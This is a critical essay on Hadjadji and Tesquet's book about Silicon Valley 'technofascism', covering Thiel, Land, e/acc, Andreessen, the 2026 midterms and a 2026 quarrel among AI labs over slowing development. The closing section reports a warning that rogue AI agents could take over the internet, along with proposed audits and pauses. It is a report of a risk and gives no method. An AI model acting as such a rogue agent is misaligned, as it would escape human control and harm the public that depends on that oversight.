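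The method works well when Thiel has explained an investment himself, as he did with PayPal and the floating settlements. Uranium is harder to interpret, because a person might invest in it to power AI, to replace coal or to make money. Thiel's early involvement with AI safety also shows how misleading a portfolio can be. Reason's old interview *'Technology Is at the Center'* introduces him as an adviser to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Gizmodo notes that Thiel once funded Yudkowsky. Anyone who inferred Thiel's views from his spending at the time would have taken him for an ally of Yudkowsky, whom he now calls a legionnaire of the Antichrist.

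### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a revolt against such worries about AI. An anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was a bit of a joke, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Fortune (2023) identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. In July 2022 he published the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which a bibliography credits jointly to Beff Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord (2022).

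In the notes, Verdon starts from the physicist Jeremy England's thermodynamic idea that matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of it and turn it into entropy, or disorder. He concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this well. In his account, life is matter that has become good at capturing energy, and intelligence helps life find more. Companies and states are larger organisms competing for resources, which he argues makes capitalism a form of intelligence too. He thinks accelerating capitalism follows the "will of the universe".

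The physics doesn't support such broad philosophical claims. One of the results Verdon relies on, Crooks's fluctuation theorem, compares a process with the same process run backwards. If the process produces entropy ΔS, it is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as its reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This helps to explain why eggs don't unscramble, but it doesn't rank every possible future by the energy it consumes. Even if physics did favor one future, nobody would be obliged to want it. In a comment under the notes, a reader gives the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

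Verdon's case against regulation comes from biology. Fisher's theorem relates how fast a population's average fitness increases to how much fitness varies within it. Verdon infers that rules which reduce variety slow progress. But Fisher was concerned with heritable variation, and fitness in his sense means success at leaving offspring. An increase in that kind of fitness need not be progress, since useless things such as junk email can also multiply.

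The movement's name mocks effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into preventing an AI catastrophe. The dispute intensified in March 2023, when an open letter called for AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. E/acc's supporters call people who want such measures "decels". They argue that people will learn how to handle AI only by building it, and that regulators can't predict a system as complicated as an economy.

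That argument makes sense when mistakes are survivable. When a bad restaurant closes, other owners can learn from its failure. Yudkowsky fears that the first serious mistake with a superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Verdon replies that higher forms of intelligence will be conscious, since unconscious ones would lose the evolutionary competition. He offers no evidence for this, and a conscious machine could still kill people. The New Atlantis reports that both founders still support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord calls "reliability engineering", but they object to letting fear direct it.

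A footnote in the notes credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but many e/acc supporters reject what he concludes from it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes the movement as nonpartisan and devoted to "human abundance", in a post that Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes with some amusement. QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, contrasts this promise with Land's original philosophy of human extinction. Land told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that "The acceleration isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached".

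Verdon is closer to Land than Tan is. In his notes he declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not live in bodies like ours, and he calls himself a post-humanist. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argues that anyone who takes e/acc's programme seriously is asking for machines to replace humanity. Verdon would answer that something he values will survive, because the machines will carry consciousness to the stars. That may not satisfy readers who wanted the abundance for themselves and their children.

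### Andreessen's upward spiral

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, because population growth and natural resources both have limits. In his account, markets spread its benefits. Better technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and this new demand creates work and funds more inventions. He calls this the "techno-capital machine", a term he credits to Land, but he restores human benefit as its purpose, insisting that "It serves us."

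As evidence that everyone gains, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Because the rest goes to society, Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". But the estimate is an average, and a large total benefit can still leave some people worse off. Andreessen also says that comparative advantage guarantees high employment in a free market, whatever machines can do. Comparative advantage means that people gain by specialising in what they do relatively well, even if somebody else does everything better. It doesn't guarantee that the work left to them will pay enough to live on.

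Andreessen is equally confident about AI. He believes it could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so slowing it down will lead to deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He has a point, since delaying a useful medicine does kill people, but he leaves out the people AI might kill. Suppose a one-year pause led to a million deaths but slightly reduced the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion of us. The pause would save lives on average if it reduced that chance by more than one in 8,000. Nobody knows the real figures, and Andreessen doesn't try to estimate them. He lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a "mass demoralization campaign", whereas Thiel at least treats the danger as real.

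Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. His list includes sustainability, tech ethics, the precautionary principle, bureaucracy and unelected experts, but also authoritarianism, monopolies and central planning. He wants "liberal democracies" to be strong, praises Enlightenment values of free discourse, and sees no conflict between profit and a welfare system for the vulnerable. These views don't sound like Yarvin's. Andreessen may be insincere, but then the case against him has to rest on his actions.

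Boussac reports that Arnaud Miranda nevertheless places both the manifesto and Thiel's essay among neoreactionary writings. Miranda lists five principles of neoreaction: natural hierarchies, a dark view of human nature, hatred of democracy, a right to secede and optimism about technology. Thiel's essay fits the principles on democracy and secession reasonably well. Andreessen's manifesto clearly fits only the one on technology, though he refers to "fallen humanity".

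In the most troubling passage, Andreessen paraphrases "a manifesto of a different time and place", writing that beauty exists only in struggle and that "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". The original is the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909 by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian poet who later supported Mussolini. Marinetti was writing about poetry, which Andreessen replaced with technology.

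### The patron saints

Marinetti's name appears at the end of Andreessen's manifesto, in a list of 56 "patron saints" whom Andreessen tells readers to study "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". Tesquet calls the list a *pochette surprise*, a lucky dip, and says no doctrinal logic could organise it. He mentions an Italian futurist and names five other people, two of whom are not on the list.

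| Name | On the list? | Role in the rest of the manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Marinetti (Tesquet's "Italian futurist") | Yes | Paraphrased without his name |
| Ayn Rand | No, but John Galt, the hero of her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, is | None |
| Friedrich Hayek | Yes | Source of the argument against central planning |
| Balaji Srinivasan | No | None |
| Ada Lovelace | Yes | None |
| Andy Warhol | Yes | Quoted on how rich and poor drink the same Coke |
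| Nick Land | Yes | Source of the "techno-capital machine" |

Andreessen's list doesn't name Rand, but it includes her character John Galt, which makes her presence obvious. Srinivasan's absence matters more, because his name would have connected the manifesto to the Network State. The two are still connected indirectly through Verdon, whose Twitter account is first on the list and whose notes mention Srinivasan and recommend an archipelago of competing network states.

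The list is also less random than Tesquet suggests. It includes Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Frédéric Bastiat, Ludwig von Mises, Milton Friedman and many other defenders of free markets, along with inventors and historians of technology. Warhol and Lovelace stand out because the rest is fairly predictable. The list leaves out Yarvin, Hoppe, Schmitt and de Maistre, but a critic looking for anti-democratic influences could point to two people it includes, Vilfredo Pareto and James Burnham, who both thought that elites always rule.

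A list like this proves that Andreessen wanted readers to associate him with these people, but not which of their ideas he accepts or whether he held his views before he read them. The list also includes Bertrand Russell, a socialist who advocated world government, which Thiel associates with the Antichrist.

There is evidence of Land's influence beyond the list. Andreessen borrows Land's vocabulary in the main text and, according to the *New Yorker* profile in Kritik Bakış, has called Land his "favorite philosopher". His firm, a16z, has also discussed Land on its podcast, as a programme description shows. Andreessen took an image from Land but reversed its meaning, since Land's machine doesn't serve people. Showing that Land also changed Andreessen's politics would require a position that Andreessen took after reading Land and that Hayek and Friedman don't already explain.

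## How does Hadjadji link these thinkers, and do the links hold?

Land expects machines to leave humanity behind, Andreessen expects them to serve it, and Yarvin mostly cares about who owns the government. Hadjadji and Tesquet don't try to find a single doctrine in these views. They think the men are united by common enemies, a belief in rule by the gifted, a network of patronage and, above all for Hadjadji, business interests.

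### Common enemies

The introduction to Hadjadji and Tesquet's joint interview lists the enemies as democratic institutions, international law, multilateralism and positive law (law that people make and can change). Hadjadji uses the idea of shared enemies to explain how billionaires ended up in a coalition with Trump's voters. She describes a coalition led by an "aristocracy of techno-capital", bosses who combine libertarianism with transhumanism, with a base in the MAGA movement, which wants national sovereignty and isolation. She calls this an improbable team and thinks it stays together because Trump keeps naming enemies, from immigrants to Barack Obama and Greta Thunberg.

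Some of the overlap is real, since Thiel also lists Thunberg as a legionnaire of the Antichrist. Immigrants are a harder case, because technology companies recruit so many of them. Tesquet admits that the allies disagree about fundamentals. He says technofascism got a cool reception at a recent National Conservatism Conference, where people who expect God to save them had little interest in being saved by machines. But he thinks a shared adversary is enough for a tactical alliance whose purpose is demolition.

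The historian Robert Paxton's account of fascism gives a reason to take such alliances seriously. Regnauld opens his book with Paxton's comparison of fascist regimes to a two-part glue, in which fascist dynamism and conservative order were separate substances bonded by a common hatred of liberalism. If Paxton is right, an alliance without shared principles can still be fascist. But that lack isn't evidence of fascism, since plenty of ordinary coalitions also depend on a common opponent.

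### The comparison with Behemoth

Verdier recalled a passage in *Apocalypse Nerds* that treats the coalition's constant turmoil as its source of energy. The passage takes its model from *Behemoth*, a 1942 study of Nazi Germany by the exiled German lawyer Franz Neumann. As Tesquet summarises it, Neumann showed that the Third Reich looked like a single block but was made up of rival factions and bureaucracies in permanent conflict. The regime drew its strength from organising that conflict, and the Führer's job was to make the factions live together.

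Tesquet sees the same pattern around Trump. He thinks Trump has no coherent ideology but an exceptional ability to produce political energy, which the factions try to exploit. He borrows Yarvin's phrase about channelling Trump's "monarchical energy" into something that will last. Vice-President JD Vance connects the technology investors with the religious and nationalist right.

Missika began to object that this is true of all power, and he had a point. Franklin Roosevelt governed with both northern trade unions and southern segregationists, so rivalry among a leader's supporters can't show that a government is fascist. Neumann argued more specifically that the party, the army, the bureaucracy and big industry each held coercive power of their own and ruled through bargains that no court or voter could overturn. Trump's factions, by contrast, compete for the favour of one elected president,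 and they lose influence when his party loses an election.

The comparison also makes the thesis difficult to disprove, because it treats quarrels among the thinkers as normal for a Behemoth, while any agreement is evidence of a common project. Hadjadji and Tesquet would need to say what kind of quarrel would count against their thesis. A reasonable example would be a lasting split in which a major faction left and worked against the others.

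Boussac starts from similar facts and is more cautious. In her review of Miranda's book, she is struck by how fragmented the neoreactionary movement is and finds its theories often incoherent and sometimes contradictory. She sees no sign that anyone except Trump could hold the far right's tendencies together. She also asks who, outside a small financial and political elite, has taken up neoreactionary ideas. For comparison, she cites the historian Lisa McGirr's *Suburban Warriors*, which found that conservative ideas changed American politics once they took root in people's daily and local lives. Nobody has yet done that research for neoreaction.

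Yet Boussac also describes a precedent that supports Hadjadji's case. From the 1950s, the writers around the magazine *National Review* "fused" anticommunists, libertarians and traditionalists to build an electoral majority. These groups disagreed about a great deal and still reshaped the Republican Party, so fragmentation doesn't make a movement harmless. But the present coalition can also be explained more simply, as a repeat of this old American strategy, without using the word "fascism".

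Tesquet replies that the charge of incoherence reflects a left-wing habit of mind. The left expects people to agree on a doctrine before they act, he says, whereas these men care only about what works. Hadjadji gives the example of Javier Milei, Argentina's president, who calls himself an anarcho-capitalist but asked Trump for a loan when his country was close to bankruptcy. Despite this inconsistency, he did well in legislative elections. Missika, who had read the exit polls, thought voters simply expected Trump's money to follow a Milei victory.

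### Rule by the gifted

Hadjadji does find one positive belief that these men share. She describes their plans to upload brains, settle other planets and postpone death as "profoundly aristocratic". When Verdier remarked that such a future might have room for a hundred thousand people, she answered that it was obviously meant for an elite. Tesquet adds the example of Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, which could in theory reach a trillion dollars. He reads the shareholders' approval as endorsing the idea that one man embodies access to the future.

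The belief fits Yarvin, who wants a chief executive with the powers of a king, and Thiel, who is contemptuous of the "unthinking demos". It fits Andreessen less well. As a venture capitalist, he makes his living by looking for unusually able founders, but he can believe that a few people produce most inventions without wanting them to govern, and he counts unelected experts among his enemies. The belief hardly fits Land, who says the gifted will be as obsolete as everyone else.

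### Patronage

Thiel's money connects people whose ideas don't quite match. Tesquet calls Vance, a bestselling author turned politician, a "political fabrication" of Thiel, who largely financed his successful 2022 Senate campaign. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, also invested in Tlon, which Yarvin co-founded to build Urbit, a decentralised computing platform.

Patronage is the easiest link to check, but it is harder to interpret. Thiel's money for Vance's Senate race shows that he wanted Vance in office, but not that Vance does what he wants. Vance has other supporters to satisfy, including the national conservatives who distrust Silicon Valley. The investment in Tlon paid for software. It also kept Yarvin in Thiel's circle and may have given him time and standing, but Founders Fund invests in many companies whose founders have no political theory.

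Hadjadji claims more broadly that in the United States "money buys power". She says the technology industry, especially crypto companies, contributed hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this money was decisive in re-electing Trump. She thinks France's limits on political donations would slow down anyone who tried the same thing there.

The midterm elections of November 2026 count against the simple version of this. *Don't Be Fooled by Elon Musk's Big Pivot* (Heer, 2026) reports that Musk gave $446 million, the most any donor has given in one electoral cycle. At least $212 million went on Texas Republicans, including Governor Greg Abbott, who lost. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* recounts how technology companies and their executives backed candidates in both parties and mostly lost. Political spending probably gets donors access to politicians more reliably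 than it wins elections.

### Hadjadji's "more Marxist" reading

When Verdier asked whether ideology now mattered more in Washington, Hadjadji answered with her "more Marxist" reading, which treats the rest of the group's ideas as a veil, like Thiel's theology. She says these men run companies, and that some have empires that together outweigh many states. Palantir, she says, is now present at nearly every level of the American government, while Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft want a share of the defence budget. She also says these companies want data, which they collect for surveillance, and the energy and minerals their data centres need.

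She overstates the role of defence when she calls it the main source of growth for the big four. Meta, for one, earns almost all its revenue from advertising. Her general point still holds, since a company can want military contracts without depending on them.

A larger difficulty is explaining why *Apocalypse Nerds* spends so much effort on the ideas, tracing them back to Joseph de Maistre, if they are a cover for interests. Verdier answered that the ideology works, because it mobilizes masses of people. Hadjadji could accept that and still hold that interests come first. The coalition would then use ideas to win support, while its richest members would be in it for contracts. But if contracts are their motive, these members should change sides when somebody else starts awarding the contracts.

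### What happened after the midterms

Missika had predicted this in an interview with Hadjadji and Tesquet, published in January 2026. He said that Thiel and Andreessen were a minority in Silicon Valley and that other executives had joined Trump out of pragmatism. They would all adapt, he said, if the midterms were fair and the Democrats won.

Tesquet replied that Trump's nationalist allies, such as his former strategist Steve Bannon, shared the suspicion that people who had changed sides once could do it again. He said they saw Jeff Bezos's and Mark Zuckerberg's displays of loyalty as mere tokens, but regarded Thiel as a central thinker of the movement, able to carry it beyond any one election. He said they also trusted the South African and venture-capital circle, which included David Sacks, a friend of Musk who was then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto.

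Anger over data centres and fear of AI helped the Democrats win heavily in November, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). Executives began adapting before the vote. *Big Tech's Left Turn* (Passantino, 2026) reports that Meta parted ways with Joel Kaplan, its main emissary to Trump's circle, in late October. Musk told his followers to vote Republican on election day and deleted the post within hours. Two weeks later he said "I'm not MAGA" and called himself a moderate, though in 2024 he had declared himself "dark MAGA".

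Palantir's Alex Karp went furthest. Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026) reports that he used the word "progressive" eight times in an interview with *Politico*, called his company's products "essentially progressive", and indicated that the Democrats had changed enough to win back his support in 2028. Tesquet had described Karp as the second "bad cop" beside Thiel. Many others kept quiet, as Tangermann notes in *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords* (2026).

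Missika's forecast held up well. Zuckerberg's company behaved as the nationalists expected, but Musk is awkward for them because he belongs to the circle they trusted. Passantino's list of people who have recently repented doesn't include Thiel or Andreessen. This is consistent with Tesquet's answer, though their silence is weak evidence that they are sincere.

These changes of tone also required little sacrifice. Democrats were about to gain the power to subpoena executives, and two senators had already told Musk to preserve documents about his satellite service in Ukraine. Heer suspects that Musk and Karp want influence over the Democrats as well. That would fit Hadjadji's material reading well, but it weakens the case for calling the whole group fascist. Opportunists did help the historical fascists into power, but they then found it much harder to leave than Musk did because there were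 no longer fair elections.

### People or structures

Points d'ancrage's *Au-delà de Thiel & Musk, comprendre le techno-fascisme comme processus structurel* (2025) criticises *Apocalypse Nerds* by name, from further left. It argues that books of this kind mistake people produced by a system for the people who designed it, and that others would replace Musk and Thiel if they disappeared. It calls this system "tokenisation", the process by which digital capitalism turns objects, relationships and thoughts into units that a computer can process and a market can exchange. It also warns that blaming a few monsters lets the rest of the business class pose as the reasonable alternative, even though bankers, insurers and pension funds rely on the same systems.

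Hadjadji agrees with much of this. She treats fascism as a process and wants to look past the men's speeches to their infrastructure. But a book built around named thinkers encourages readers to look for culprits. The executives' behaviour after the midterms also supports the blog's warning that a change of tone may not change the business.

The structural argument is too broad. If every firm that uses algorithms takes part in tokenisation, the concept can't explain why Thiel financed Vance while other investors backed Democrats. The argument also depends partly on a double meaning. A language model breaks text into "tokens" to process it, which is different from putting a price on it. According to the blog, tokenised capitalism leaves no room for independent judgement, yet a year later American voters judged the data centres for themselves.

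Regnauld's objection is more modest. He treats the reactionary current as one tendency in technology among others, so he wants to identify its members and trace how they gain influence in France. He compares it with "reactionary modernism", the historian Jeffrey Herf's name for the combination of anti-liberal politics and enthusiasm for machines that contributed to Nazism. Regnauld also thinks the focus on American billionaires is counterproductive because it makes the problem look foreign. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for French data centres at around the time Vance criticised European regulation in Paris. Regnauld thinks their public confrontation hid their agreement that everything should be digitised.

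He told an interviewer that "technology is not intrinsically fascist" (Lefèvre, 2026, *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*). Hadjadji needn't disagree, since she also says Silicon Valley has never been politically uniform. But when she says "they" want to weaken the state or escape death, the reader can't tell whether she means Thiel and a few friends or the whole industry.

### The quarrel over AI

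The grouping is weakest on artificial intelligence. When presenting the book, the bookshop Café-Librairie Michèle Firk grouped the accelerationists with Nick Bostrom, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the longtermists, who hold that improving the far future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Hadjadji and Tesquet don't mention Bostrom, Altman or longtermism in their conversation with Verdier and Missika, so the grouping may be the bookshop's own.

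There are reasons to link longtermists with accelerationists such as Verdon. According to *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, The New Republic's hostile review of the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the good future requires faster growth and technological progress, then artificial intelligence, and finally the conquest of space by beings only remotely related to us. This resembles Verdon's vision of machines carrying consciousness to the stars. Someone who objects to such a future, as Hadjadji does when she criticises transhumanism, may not care much which group is pursuing it.

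But the groups disagree about whether humanity will survive the transition. Effective accelerationists rebelled against the worry about existential risk, a concept Bostrom developed. In 2026 the disagreement became a dispute about law.

In early September, OpenAI was publicly asking for someone to slow the AI race (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that developers must pace their work and warning that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses. Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed the same afternoon. Sacks challenged the companies to slow down voluntarily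 and said that otherwise their plea was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit.

Amodei gave details on 30 November, suggesting mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working in the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. Under his proposal, the government could also block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Sacks again objected to "regulatory capture", because large labs could afford the fixed costs but makers of small custom models could not. They add that safety advocates also worry about small models, since users can download them and remove the safeguards.

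Musk and Sacks, whom Tesquet had named together as allies, took opposite sides on the most important question in their industry. Altman, whom the bookshop had placed beside the accelerationists, wanted limits that they reject. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) describes how Trump sided with Sacks and warned that tighter rules could help China. Anyone who expects a technofascist bloc to favour acceleration has to explain why some of its richest supposed members asked the state to restrain them.

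A possible explanation, following Hadjadji's material reading, is that the big labs want rules that will hurt their competitors. Sacks gives the same explanation, looking for a commercial motive behind Amodei's talk of catastrophe much as Hadjadji does with Thiel's talk of the Antichrist.

The motive is plausible, and Berkowitz suggests the companies also hoped to avoid a harsher crackdown. But some of their decisions were costly. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, and Altman put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public, citing safety work. A commercial motive also doesn't make a warning false. The merit of Amodei's plan depends on whether the danger is real and whether his rules would reduce it.

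### Where Hadjadji would fight

Hadjadji thinks resistance should focus on what these men will leave behind: ever larger data centres, limitless extraction of resources, and increasingly integrated and private infrastructure. Verdier suggested that the problem with AI was its owners rather than the technology, since governments could have chosen open-source models, public research and public infrastructure. Hadjadji answered that a handful of companies now produce most AI. She wouldn't stop public researchers or people who build small local systems, but she wants the left to oppose the industry much more openly. Her main example is American towns where households pay higher electricity prices after a data centre opens.

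Energy figures support her concern. Regnauld cites an estimate by the Shift Project, a French think tank, that European data centres will use 165 to 200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 97 in 2023. By 2035 they could account for nearly 7.5% of the continent's consumption, three times their present share. He welcomes local campaigns against data centres but doubts these will be enough unless people also gain democratic control over what gets built and why.

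Hadjadji chose a politically effective target in data centres. Within a year of the interview, anger about them had helped to defeat Trump's party, and Tangermann reports that Google and Microsoft were making concessions to win the public over. Her programme still addresses only half of the dispute of 2026. A company could obey all of Amodei's rules and keep building the data centres she opposes, but she doesn't say what should happen if a publicly owned data centre running on clean power trains a system that nobody can control.
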